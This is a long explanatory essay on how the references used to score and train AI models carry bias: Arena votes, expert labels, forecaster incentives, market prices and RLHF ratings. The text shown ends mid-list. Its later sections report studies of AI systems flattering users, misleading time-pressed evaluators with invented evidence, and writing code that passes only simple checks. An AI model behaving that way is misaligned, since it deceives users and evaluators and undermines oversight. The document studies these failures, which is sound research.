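Arena ranks AI models by public vote, so it needs no answer key. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley launched it in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. Anyone can type a request, read replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Users see the models' names only after voting. Arena turns the votes into ratings, and a model rated 100 points above another wins about 64% of the time. Because voters choose their own questions, developers can't memorise the test. Voters get free access to the models but no payment, and they face no penalty for choosing a false answer.

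Voters therefore reward whatever they can judge at a glance. In August 2024, Arena's operators published rankings that tried to separate style from content. They modelled the log-odds that A beats B as

(rating of A − rating of B) + γ × (difference in style),

where style included the length of the reply and its use of headings, lists and bold text. Length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose in the ranking and GPT-4o mini fell. The method can overcorrect, since a longer answer is sometimes better because it contains more, and it can't remove qualities that nobody has measured, such as flattery.

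Developers had a reason to learn what voters liked. In April 2025, Meta announced that Llama 4 Maverick had taken second place on Arena. Meta had tuned the version on Arena, an experimental one, for conversation, and it differed from the model people could download. Arena's operators published more than 2,000 of its contests, in which it often gave long, chatty replies full of emojis. They also tightened their rules and tested the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd.

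Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Singh and co-authors, reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on Arena before the Llama 4 launch. Private testing lets a developer publish its best result and withhold the others. If 27 equally good versions have ratings with a standard error of 5 points, the highest rating will be about 10 points too high on average, by luck. Arena's operators disputed parts of the study and said that any developer could submit as many versions as it liked.

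Collecting new votes on the chosen version would correct for a lucky score, but not for an advantage gained by tuning the model to voters' tastes, because the new voters share those tastes. Arena can still show which assistant people enjoy using, which may be what a company selling one wants to know. But votes are poor evidence that a medical answer is accurate when the voters asked the question because they didn't know the answer.

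## Experts with reputations, fees and liability at stake

A radiologist can judge medical answers that most Arena voters can't, so developers often use expert opinion as the answer key for medical and financial models. But an expert's income, reputation and legal risk can depend on what they put on record. Experts also have to answer when the evidence doesn't settle the question, and people can easily mistake the resulting errors for the effects of incentives.

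### Five AI tools in a US hospital

*Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) draws on 11 months of observation in a hospital's radiology department as its managers, most of them practising radiologists, decided whether to adopt five AI tools. All five had strong published scores. For most of them the score was the AUC, the chance that a tool rates a random diseased case as more suspicious than a random healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The brain tumour tool's scores instead measure how well its outlines match an expert's.

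| Task | Published score | Labels behind the published score | Labels in the hospital's own trial | Taken further? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outline brain tumours | 0.79 to 0.91 | One of four experts, checked by a neuroradiologist | One senior neuroradiologist | Yes |
| Judge bone age from a hand X-ray | 0.99 | Average of three radiologists | Average of two radiologists | Yes |
| Sort chest X-rays by urgency | 0.85 to 0.97 | Four radiologists | Consensus of two radiologists | Yes |
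| Find cancer on mammograms | 0.93 | Biopsy results | Mostly one radiologist | Unclear |
| Classify lumps on breast ultrasound | 0.88 | Biopsy, or a diagnosis at one year | Mostly one radiologist | Unclear |

None of the tools met expectations when the hospital tried them. The brain tumour tool included half the scalp in one outline and missed important parts of the tumour. The main text of the study gives no scores for these trials, so it is hard to judge how far performance fell.

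The managers looked for an explanation in the labels. Lebovitz and colleagues distinguish an expert's *know-what*, the answer they record, from their *know-how*, how they reach it in practice. A radiologist reading a mammogram normally compares it with the patient's earlier images, and the profession regards skipping this comparison as malpractice. The radiologists who read mammograms for the developers saw only the current image, because the developers wanted them to have the same information as the model.

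The published accounts conflict on what those readings were for. *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2023) describes them as the labels that the developers tested the tool against, but a table in the 2021 study lists biopsy results instead. If the readings were the labels, the tool's score measured its agreement with opinions that the radiologists had formed without half their usual evidence. If biopsies were the labels, the tool's score was sound, but its reported lead of 0.11 over the radiologists was probably too large, because they had worked without that evidence.

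The hospital's own labels weren't clearly better than the developers'. For the two breast tools, the table implies that they were worse, since the developers had used biopsies or follow-up and the hospital relied mostly on one radiologist's opinion. One manager said of the mammogram trial that the model was often wrong and so was the radiologist. The future of both tools was left in doubt, and the hospital may have passed over them partly because its reference was weaker.

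Most of the gap that Lebovitz and colleagues describe comes from uncertainty and missing information. Radiologists disagree with one another, and sometimes with their own earlier readings, even when they have the same images and nothing to gain. Neuroradiologists have several accepted ways to draw a tumour's boundary, which give different answers. The study cites research that puts diagnostic errors at 10% to 20% of cases. If 15% of yes/no labels are wrong, a perfect tool will appear right only 85% of the time.

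Incentives mainly affect how people choose the labels. Biopsies and long follow-up are expensive, while an existing diagnosis or a quick panel is cheap, and the 2023 article suggests that vendors may also want to show their tools in the best light. The hospital had its own priorities too. Its managers changed the chest X-ray tool's label for an enlarged heart from "abnormal" to "normal", which altered how many patients the tool would move up the queue. The researchers didn't measure these incentives, so the study can't show what share of the disappointing results the incentives caused.

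### Diagnoses recorded with a lawsuit in mind

Fear of a lawsuit can change a pathologist's label, as some of those surveyed by Titus and colleagues admitted. Suppose a cautious pathologist labels 20 melanomas and five benign lesions as melanoma. Measured against those labels, a model that classifies all 25 lesions correctly will seem to have found only 80% of the melanomas.

The legal incentive varies between specialties. According to Lebovitz and colleagues, radiologists sued over a missed diagnosis can defend themselves by showing that they followed professional procedure. This defense should give them more reason to work carefully than to favor any particular answer.

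Developers can avoid much of the legal pressure by paying a panel to label old cases, since a research label doesn't determine anyone's treatment. But the panel usually sees less evidence than the treating doctor did. The diagnosis in the patient's record may reflect more legal caution, so developers have to decide which problem is worse for the task.

### How reputation changes a forecast

Economists can study these pressures more precisely in forecasting, because the true figure eventually arrives. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, start with an expectation that everyone shares, such as growth of 2% next year. Each forecaster also has a private signal, which equals the true figure plus a random error. Let ν be the precision of the shared expectation (one divided by its variance) and τ the precision of the signal. An honest forecast is

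w × signal + (1 − w) × shared expectation, where w = τ/(τ + ν).

If the two are equally precise, w is 0.5, and a forecaster with a signal of 4% honestly forecasts 3%.

Now suppose clients take forecasts at face value and judge forecasters by how accurate their private information proves. Clients would infer a signal of 4% from a forecast of 3%. The forecaster expects growth of 3%, and so expects that signal to look one point too high. If the forecaster predicts 2.5% instead, clients infer a signal of 3%, which matches the growth the forecaster expects. The forecast's weight on the signal falls from w to w², or from 0.5 to 0.25.

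This shading works only while clients take forecasts at face value. Once clients expect it, they will correct for it, and forecasters will want to shade further. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that no stable outcome reveals everything the forecaster knows. In the simplest stable outcome that reveals anything, the forecaster can credibly report only whether the signal was above or below the shared expectation. If the shared expectation and the signal each have a standard deviation of one percentage point, the forecaster will announce only about 2.6% or 1.4%. The forecasts no longer lean toward the consensus, but their average squared error rises from 0.50 to 0.68.

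A prize for the most accurate forecast has the opposite effect. If growth is near 2%, many forecasters will be close and will have to share the credit. A correct forecast far from 2% has few rivals, so it pays to move away from the crowd. With a very large number of contestants, the weight on the signal becomes

(√(τ² + 4τν) − τ)/(2ν),

which is 0.62 in this example and gives a forecast of 3.24%.

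Exaggeration makes each forecast worse, but it can improve the consensus. With many forecasters and independent errors, the average signal is close to the truth. If growth turns out to be 4%, the average forecast will be 3% when everyone is honest, 2.5% when everyone shades and 3.24% when everyone is competing for the prize. Honest forecasters each give some weight to the shared expectation of 2%, so their average gives it too much. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) cite a similar result in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, but note that better methods of combining forecasts can exploit honest reports. In this example, an evaluator who knew that everyone was honest could correct the average by doubling its distance from 2%.

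It is less clear which experts will stay near the consensus and which will exaggerate. Carvalho and Larson (2012), in *A Consensual Linear Opinion Pool*, repeat a suggestion from 1983 that experts with a reputation to protect stay near the likely consensus, while those with one to build overstate outcomes they think others will underrate. But Ottaviani and Sørensen cite a study by Lamont in which older economic forecasters strayed further from the consensus than younger ones. They suggest that forecasters who know they are good want to show it by departing from the consensus, since well-informed people's estimates move further from what everyone already believes. Beginners who are unsure of their ability have more reason to stay near the consensus.

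Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011), in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, combine the two motives in one model and find that forecasters are honest only when the motives happen to cancel out. The reputational part has some laboratory support. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, participants who wanted to seem well informed were more likely to report truthfully when the state of the world was more uncertain. The theory predicts this, because there is less of a shared expectation to conform to, but it didn't predict two other behaviours in the experiment.

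Researchers can test for shading in real forecasts because the error in an honest forecast can't be predicted from the forecast itself. Forecasters are exaggerating if their above-consensus forecasts usually turn out too high, and holding back if those forecasts usually turn out too low. The studies of company-earnings forecasts that Ottaviani and Sørensen consider most careful found exaggeration, which is evidence against the common complaint that analysts merely herd. Earlier researchers had questioned such results because one unexpected event can make every analyst wrong together, leaving far fewer independent observations than forecasts, but these studies allowed for that.

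### Contests that reward honest forecasts

Witkowski and colleagues give a simple example of how prizes for yes/no forecasts can reward dishonesty. One forecaster thinks an event is 80% likely, and another thinks it is 90% likely. If both report honestly, the first forecaster gets the better score only if the event doesn't happen, which they consider 20% likely. If they instead report anything above 90%, they win whenever the event happens, which they consider 80% likely. Reporting 95% worsens their expected Brier score from 0.16 to 0.18 but quadruples their chance of winning the prize.

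The winner of a 2017 contest on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, said that he had modelled both the basketball games and his competitors' likely submissions. He then looked for the entry with the best chance of a prize.

Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) prove in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that adding questions to a contest doesn't remove the problem, because a forecaster who is far ahead can still gain by being too cautious. Suppose one contestant knows that each of many independent events is 90% likely, and everyone else answers 50%. The informed contestant wins with honest forecasts if more than 70% of the events happen, and with forecasts of 70% if more than 60% happen. Reporting 70% is therefore safer, though it helps only slightly in a long contest, where so many failures are very unlikely. Monroe and colleagues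 also show that two contestants will be nearly honest if both think they can win and neither can predict the other's forecasts well.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honesty strictly best for everyone unless it leaves something to chance. Their remedy is a lottery in which better scores buy better odds. With two contestants, the first wins with probability

½ + ½ × (second's Brier score − first's Brier score).

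In the earlier example, the forecaster who believes the probability is 80% has a 50.5% chance of winning by reporting it honestly and a 49.4% chance by reporting 95%. Honesty is now the best strategy, but a better forecaster's chance of winning is barely above 50%. For a contest with many events, the organiser can run one lottery per event and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries.

This lottery needs many events to find the best contestant. For n contestants, the number grows with n log n, compared with log n for an ordinary contest with honest entrants, according to Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) in *WOMAC*. They know of no significant competition that has used the lottery or a later version that needs fewer events, and they think organisers dislike leaving the result to chance.

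WOMAC, a scoring method for forecasting contests, scores each contestant against the average forecast of the most accurate other contestants, in practice about the top 5%. Outcomes determine who belongs to that group, which makes it harder for a poorly informed crowd to set the standard. In data from two past tournaments, one with 1,683 forecasters and 50 questions, WOMAC scores predicted people's accuracy on other questions better than ordinary scores did. But the contestants had made their forecasts under the tournaments' original scoring rules, so the test can't show whether WOMAC would make people more honest. WOMAC could also penalise a contestant who knows something that none of the top forecasters do, as scoring against a market price does.

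Impatience can distort forecasts even when nobody is competing for a single prize. A question such as "Will this happen by 2030?" can resolve as yes next month, but it can't resolve as no until the end of 2029. A forecaster who wants credit soon therefore has a reason to lean toward yes. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) finds that this substantially inflates forecasts on Metaculus and concludes that better incentives could do little in practice to remove the effect. An evaluator who uses Metaculus forecasts as the reference would favour models that overestimate how soon things will happen.

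### Analysts' forecasts of company earnings

Stock analysts have further reasons to make optimistic forecasts. An analyst's employer may want investment-banking business from the company the analyst covers, and the analyst may depend on that company's managers for information. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite two studies of partisan bias among stock analysts, but leave this bias out of their model, in which forecasters don't care what investors do.

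Analysts' optimism is well documented. In *Man versus Machine Learning* (2023), van Binsbergen, Han and Lopez-Lira used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to build a benchmark from company accounts, economic data and the analysts' own forecasts. Analysts' forecasts were on average higher than this benchmark, and the gap was larger for earnings further in the future. Companies with the most inflated forecasts were more likely to issue new shares, perhaps because their managers knew investors expected too much.

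The researchers take no position on why analysts are too optimistic, so their results don't show that investment banking or access to managers is to blame. They cite work by Scherbina, who found that earnings tend to disappoint when more analysts stop updating their forecasts, which suggests that some analysts stay silent rather than publish bad news. This could explain part of the optimism, since it could make the consensus too high even if every analyst who still updates their forecast is honest.

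The direction of the error may also change over time. Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki, as described by van Binsbergen and colleagues, argued that analysts start too optimistic, lower their forecasts as the announcement approaches and end slightly too low, so that the company can beat them. Suppose the consensus for a company's earnings per share is $1.10 a year before the announcement and $0.98 the day before, and the company reports $1.00. Judged against the consensus, a model that forecast $1.00 throughout would look ten cents too pessimistic at first and two cents too optimistic at the end. Subtracting a fixed amount from the consensus would not correct both errors.

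The choice of reference can also decide which model scores better. If the consensus forecast is $1.10 and reported earnings are $1.00, a model that forecasts $1.09 is closer to the consensus, but one that forecasts $1.02 is much closer to reported earnings. Judging models by the consensus would penalise them for correcting analysts' optimism, which is one of the main ways they can improve on analysts.

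When researchers do use reported earnings, analysts are harder to beat than their biases suggest. *Expectations Matter* reports that 80% of the machine-learning forecasts it tested were less accurate than the analysts'. The best one beat the analysts consistently by correcting their predictable errors, such as those related to an analyst's past mistakes. A researcher who tests many designs and reports only the best may make the technology look better than it is. *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine* (2022) finds that analysts have a greater advantage with complex companies whose assets are intangible, while machines do better when clear information is plentiful.

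Van Binsbergen and colleagues also found that analysts' forecasts contain information missing from the study's public data, and that simple linear models did worse than the analysts. The forecasts were a useful input to a model trained on actual earnings, though they would have been poor ground truth for it.

### Panels, anonymity and later outcomes

Defenders of expert references reply that evaluators can use panels to settle disagreements, keep the experts anonymous or check their judgments against later events. Panels are the easiest to arrange, but they help only if the experts are trying to answer the same question. At the hospital, the managers doubted a brain tumour label even though it met the department's own protocol. They then found that each of them would have drawn the tumour differently. A vote would have produced a label without showing which method was best for the patient.

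The organisers of the US Survey of Professional Forecasters withhold participants' names to remove the fear of public embarrassment. But Ottaviani and Sørensen cite an analysis of the survey by Stark, who concluded that participants face much the same incentives as forecasters whose names are published. A likely reason is that professionals submit the forecasts they already sell to clients, so anonymity in the survey can't remove distortions those forecasts already contain.

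Withholding evidence from experts differs from hiding their names because it changes the task they perform. The developers of the mammogram tool kept the earlier images from their radiologists, so they measured how well radiologists do a job they never do in practice. A better comparison would let the radiologists use everything they normally use, even if the model can't.

A public commitment to reward small errors would do more than anonymity to keep forecasters honest. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that if clients promise in advance to judge each forecast only by its distance from the outcome, honesty becomes the best strategy. Such a commitment is hard to arrange because clients also want to know who is talented, and people remember who came first more easily than how large anyone's error was.

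Checking experts' judgments against outcomes has achieved the most where outcomes arrive quickly. Companies report earnings every quarter, and researchers used those reports to measure the analysts' optimism and train models to correct it. One of the hospital's managers pointed out that in breast cancer it takes at least a year to discover that a scan was wrongly judged clear. The hospital's ultrasound trial used biopsies where patients had them and three months of follow-up where a doctor had recommended it, but most cases had only one radiologist's opinion. According to the 2023 article, the managers who examined the mammogram tool's labels decided to design a new tool with better labels.

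## Whether a trained model inherits the errors of its reference

Accurate labels are expensive, so developers need to know how much of the error in cheaper ones would end up in a trained model. A model trained to predict its targets reproduces the errors that follow a pattern and averages out the ones that don't. A model trained to maximize raters' approval can become more biased than the raters themselves.

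### What a model learns from flawed targets

Developers usually train a forecasting model by comparing its answers with targets and adjusting the model to reduce the average error. Suppose a group of questions look alike to the model, so that it gives them all the same answer q. If t̄ is the average of their targets, the average squared error is

(q − t̄)² + the variance of the targets.

The model can't affect the variance, so its best prediction is t̄. The same holds for log loss, −t ln q − (1 − t) ln(1 − q), the other common choice.

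Suppose events of one kind happen 4% of the time, but contracts on them cost 6 cents on average. A model trained on the prices learns to predict 6%. More data will average out any scatter there may be in individual prices, but this only brings the model closer to the wrong number. If the model is trained on outcomes, its estimate approaches 4%, though slowly. As in scoring, it takes about 100 outcomes to match the accuracy of a price that is off by 2 percentage points.

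Random mistakes in yes/no labels don't cancel out in the average. If annotators flip 10% of labels at random, items that are truly "yes" 4% of the time will be labeled "yes" 13.2% of the time, and a model trained on those labels will learn 13.2%. Its most likely answer for each of these items is still "no", which is correct. Random flips therefore distort a model's probabilities but don't change its most likely answer, as long as annotators flip fewer than half the labels.

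### Training on market prices

Levy's small Qwen models show what training on prices can achieve. For each of the 512 Polymarket questions, the model read a short news summary written by another AI system and produced 16 forecasts, and the training strengthened whichever came closest to the market price. Levy measured closeness with a logarithmic score, on which values nearer zero are better:

| Model | Before training | After training |
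|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | −1.661 | −0.415 |
| Qwen, 3 billion | −0.975 | −0.305 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | −0.995 | −0.406 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (not trained on the prices) | −0.62 | |

The three model sizes ended up about equal, given how much the runs varied. Levy suspects the summaries limited all three. One summary wrongly implied that a question about an Israel–Iran ceasefire had already resolved as yes, and the model answered 100% while the market stood at 0.6%. With longer summaries, Claude improved much more than the small models.

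In the October 2026 note, Levy also regrets testing the models on questions from the same period as the training questions. Eight of the 1,024 summaries contained the market price or something close to it. Levy calculates that this could change the gap between two models by at most 0.039, far less than the lead over Claude.

A more serious limitation is that scores based on closeness to the price can't show whether the models learned the market's errors. Many of the questions must have resolved since, so anyone with the saved forecasts could now score them against outcomes.

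Levy also trained models on the outcomes of resolved questions from Manifold and Metaculus, and they ended up answering 50% to every question. Models in the arithmetic test had likewise learned nothing useful from random draws, so outcomes seemed too noisy to train on. But both experiments used a training method that was later found to have a fault.

### Why one training method produces overconfidence

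The method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which many developers use to train models on mathematics and programming. The model answers each question several times, and each answer receives a reward. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Answers with above-average rewards become more likely.

Dividing by the standard deviation can make a model overconfident when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose an event has an 80% chance, and the model makes two forecasts, 80% and 90%. The 90% forecast has the better Brier score by 0.03 if the event happens, and the 80% forecast has the better score by 0.17 if it doesn't. On average, the 80% forecast scores better by 0.01, as it should. But with only two forecasts, dividing by the standard deviation turns every win into +1 and every loss into −1, whatever the margin.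 The 90% forecast wins four times out of five, so training pushes the model towards 90% and eventually towards certainty. A forecasting contest with a single prize rewards exaggeration for much the same reason.

Bereket and Leskovec demonstrated the fault in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) with 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories. Each category had its own true rate of "yes" answers, but the model saw only individual answers of 0 or 1. With standard GRPO, it learned to predict 1% for every category with a rate below half and 99% for those above half, the most extreme answers available. Its average calibration error was 0.239. Removing the division from GRPO reduced the error to 0.002, and two other training methods did about as well.

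They found the same pattern when they trained a language model to predict whether disabling a gene would have a strong effect on cells. The calibration error was 0.292 with standard GRPO and 0.036 without the division. Accuracy was almost the same in both cases (67% and 68%), so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. The training data were real experimental results, which means a model can be badly wrong about probabilities even when its reference is sound.

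The fault may explain why Levy's models learned nothing from random draws in the arithmetic test. It doesn't obviously explain why the forecasting models settled on 50%, because the fault pushes forecasts towards 0% and 100%. Those models may have had too few questions.

### Training on outcomes

Developers who avoided the fault have had more success training on outcomes. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) trained a model with 14 billion parameters on 10,000 resolved Polymarket questions and 100,000 automatically generated ones. On 1,265 later questions, the combined forecast from seven runs had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.190, compared with 0.215 for the same model before this training, 0.202 for OpenAI's much larger o1 and 0.151 for the market.

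Even so, simulated bets based on the model's forecasts, at one share per question, earned $52 after an allowance for costs, compared with $39 for bets based on o1's. This suggests the model had learned some things the price didn't reflect, which training on prices would have discouraged.

Turtel and colleagues also saw the GRPO fault. With the standard method, 39.3% of forecasts were within 10 points of 0 or 100%, against 7.9% without the division. Extreme forecasts aren't necessarily wrong, since about two-thirds of Kalshi prices are equally extreme. But the model also gave a probability of exactly zero to events that were merely unlikely, such as Donald Trump saying "Ukraine" at least 20 times during a press event.

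Larger models have also improved. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on outcomes alone improved a 32-billion-parameter model's Brier score by 27% and halved its calibration error. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions drawn from news events and tested it on another 965. With the Brier score as the reward, the model's Brier score fell from 0.186 to 0.165. Always forecasting 28.5%, the share of the events that happened, would have scored 0.204.

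Several of the researchers behind these three studies work at Lightning Rod Labs, which makes the software that generated many of the questions, so independent results would be valuable. One such result comes from *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026), which used more than 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions to train a model to search for its own evidence. The model's calibration improved by 30% to 40%. On 265 questions, it scored 0.254 against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, where lower is better, but luck could easily produce a gap that small. On the usual Brier scale, both did slightly worse than always answering 50%, which would score 0.25.

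These results are good evidence that a model can learn from outcomes, given thousands of questions and a suitable method. They don't show that outcomes are better targets than prices, because none of these studies reports training the same model on both.

### Choosing between prices and outcomes, or mixing them

The position paper *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* uses a simulation to work out when market prices or outcomes are the better training target. Its example question, asked in December 2023, is whether SpaceX would return a spacecraft from orbit by June 2024. The simulation compares how close the average December price, the average February price and the average outcome come to the true probability as the number of similar events varies. The December price is closest when there are few events, and the outcome is closest when there are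 many. In between, the February price can be closest, because by then traders know how the early tests went.

The number of *similar* events is what counts, and it can be small even in a huge dataset. If prices for close elections are typically 5 points too high, it takes about 100 outcomes to estimate the probabilities as accurately as the prices do. The United States would take 400 years to hold that many presidential elections. A model can learn something from elections elsewhere, but each one helps less the more it differs from American ones.

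Repeating the same questions is no substitute for having more of them. A model trained many times on the same election can memorise who won, and its forecast will then approach 0 or 100%. Turtel and colleagues trained their model on each question only once because further passes caused severe overfitting.

Mixing the price and the outcome into one target is a compromise. If the price has a weight of w, the average target is off by w times the price's error, and the variance due to chance falls to (1 − w)² of its original size. With a weight of 30%, a model learns an error of 0.6 points from a price that is off by 2 points, and the variance falls by about half. According to the position paper, Halawi and co-authors combined the two differently. If the market price was 60% and the event happened, they counted any forecast from 60% to 75% as correct.

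The most direct evidence on mixtures comes from the merger model, whose training gives the market's probability a weight of 30% when companies announce a deal. Suppose that a week after the forecast date, the target company's share price implies a 90% chance of a good outcome for its shareholders. The model is then trained to predict a 73% chance of a bad outcome if the deal goes on to fail without a better offer, and a 3% chance if it closes. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* tested the trained model on 404 later deals. Its error score was 0.151, compared with 0.181 for a version trained without market probabilities and 0.199 for the market itself after recalibration.

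Using a small amount of the market price in training thus helped produce a model that beat the market. The model's forecasts had a correlation of only 0.36 with the market's, so it wasn't just repeating them. But its lead over the market should be treated with some caution, because the score gives successes and failures equal total weight, although about 84% of deals close. Under that weighting, someone who knew only how often deals succeed would do best by answering 50%. This puts market probabilities that reflect the actual success rate at a disadvantage, and the developers had also trained their model on extra copies of failed deals. The comparison between the two versions of the model is fairer, since both were trained with the extra copies.

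Developers might also skip the training and adjust the model's forecasts after it makes them. Xu et al. call for controlled comparisons of the two approaches. The merger study includes a partial comparison. Recalibration improved the untrained model's score from 0.201 to 0.186, about a third of the improvement from training.

### What assistants learn from raters

Chat assistants learn partly from people's opinions of their answers. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters choose the better of two responses. Developers train a *reward model* to predict those choices, then train the assistant to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. If raters prefer answers that agree with them, the assistant may learn *sycophancy*, the habit of agreeing with users or flattering them when it shouldn't.

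*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found sycophancy in all five assistants it tested. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when users challenged its answers. To see whether raters had encouraged this, the researchers analysed 15,000 comparisons from a public dataset, using 23 features of the responses. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which response raters chose. Raters also favoured truthful responses, and no single feature changed the probability of a response being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

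A preference that small can still have a large effect, because the second stage of training doesn't stop at the average label. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version in which the trained assistant gives each response with a probability proportional to

(original probability) × exp(β × reward),

where β is the strength of the training. Suppose an assistant originally agrees with a user's false claim 30% of the time, and 60% of raters prefer the agreeable answer to a correction. A standard reward model then scores agreement higher by ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. With β = 1, the assistant will agree 39% of the time. With β = 5, it will agree 76% of the time, more often than the raters preferred it. A forecasting model trained on overpriced contracts would at least stop at the market price.

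The reward model averages the log-odds of raters' choices, so a few blatant falsehoods that nearly all raters reject can outweigh many mild preferences for agreement. For example, if 60% of raters prefer the agreeable answer in each of nine comparisons, but 99% prefer the correction in the tenth comparison, the average favours the correction.

Shapira and colleagues then checked public reward models on prompts in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The responses that agreed had the higher average reward on 30% to 40% of prompts. Generating more responses and keeping the one with the highest reward increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the rest. Optimising for raters' preferences can therefore also reduce sycophancy, which fits the mixed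 results Sharma and colleagues got when they optimised responses using Claude 2's reward model.

Raters can also reward persuasive mistakes, even when they are paid to be right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct. They earned $3 if they were right and $1.50 if they were wrong. A model argued for one of the answers. After the researchers trained it with a reward model built from human judgments, evaluators approved its answers more often, but the answers were hardly more accurate. When the model was wrong, evaluators accepted its answer 65.1% of the time, up from 41.0% before training. Overall, they were wrong 58.5% of the time, more often than if they had guessed at random.

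The trained model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence. In a separate programming test, the model was rewarded for passing the two simplest checks, which resembled the ones human evaluators wrote for themselves. It learned to write programs that passed those checks but failed harder ones, and that were more difficult to read. Evaluators had a reason to be careful because of the bonus, but they didn't have time to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (several thousand words). These were small models from 2023, so the effect may be larger or smaller today.

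The problem has also appeared in a widely used product. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering, as *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts.

### How much of the flattery comes from raters

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) at Meta provide the best evidence that raters are less to blame. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, they point out that agreement is often appropriate because users are often right. They used a language model to judge how far each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. In three datasets of human preferences, raters chose the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. These differences were often largest where the user was right.

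This weakens the claim that raters simply like flattery. The ratings could still teach a model to flatter, though, because strong training can magnify a small preference. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on a dataset full of valid claims might also learn that agreement is rewarded in general, and could then agree with invalid claims too.

Whether raters favour agreement depends heavily on the dataset. On invalid claims about morality or relationships, raters on Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries designed to capture diverse values, raters favoured the less agreeable response by 2.3 points. Shapira and colleagues had conjectured that people are more likely to reward agreement when they rate answers to their own prompts, because they may share the mistake in the prompt. Arena voters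 write their own prompts, which fits this conjecture, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

Some sycophancy has other causes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching profile of the user before a question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average across 14 models, without further training. Replacing human raters with an AI judge doesn't necessarily help. When the researchers trained a small model with judges told to value qualities such as empathy and supportiveness, it agreed inappropriately about 3 points more often than when the judges were told to play those qualities down. They had chosen values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

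Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false claim. In the example above, a penalty of 0.41 would cancel the raters' preference, and the assistant would again agree 30% of the time. But someone has to identify the false claims. As with the health algorithm that predicted costs, the fix requires information that the original labels don't contain.

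### When a model outperforms its labels

A trained model can also be more accurate than the people who labelled its data. Suppose annotators label 80% of news pairs correctly and their mistakes are random. Among pairs that truly match, 80% have the label "match", so a model that learns the pattern will predict "match" for all of them. With enough data and a clear enough pattern, it could be right every time. It would still score only 80% if an evaluator tested it against more labels from the same annotators.

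Now suppose the annotators are wrong on 20% of pairs because they read only the headlines. The model also receives the headlines, so it can learn the same shortcut and score 100% against the annotators' labels while being right on only 80% of pairs. The evaluator would rank it above the model that was always right.

In favourable cases, a trained model can be more accurate than its labels, as with the artificial questions in Bereket and Leskovec's experiment. Every label was 0 or 1, yet the model learned rates in between that were better forecasts than any single label. A related approach, weak-to-strong training, uses labels from a weaker model to train a stronger one. In 2023, Burns and co-authors at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2, and on language tasks GPT-4 became considerably more accurate than its labels. GPT-4 already had much of the ability it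 needed, so the labels mainly had to indicate the task. The gains were much smaller when the task was predicting which chatbot response people would prefer.

In all these cases, the labels' errors must be hard to predict from what the model sees. A slip of the mouse and a large trade that happens to move a price just before a benchmark records it both meet this condition. The favourite-longshot bias does not, because a model can usually tell from the question that an event is unlikely. The tendency of political prices to stay too close to 50 cents also fails the condition, because the subject is obvious, and so does a pathologist's habit of upgrading odd-looking moles.

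A model trained only on prices can beat the market to some extent by averaging out random errors across similar questions. But it can't learn from prices alone that the market overprices longshots. Training on a mixture of prices and outcomes would reduce this error, and training on enough outcomes would remove it.

Hiding the feature that predicts the error may not help, because other features can serve as proxies for it. In the health algorithm, for example, patients' past costs could serve as a proxy for race.

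## Whether resolved outcomes are a cleaner reference

Training on outcomes can correct a market's bias only if the recorded outcomes are right. They nearly always are for basketball games. But to decide whether two governments have reached a deal, someone has to weigh the evidence and apply the contract's wording, and on Polymarket the people who do this may have bets on the answer.

### How Polymarket settles a question

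Kalshi settles its own contracts. Polymarket uses a price feed for short-term cryptocurrency contracts and leaves most other questions to UMA, a separate system in which holders of a crypto token vote on disputes. According to Polymarket's documentation, the process has four steps:

1. Someone proposes an answer and posts a bond, typically $750.
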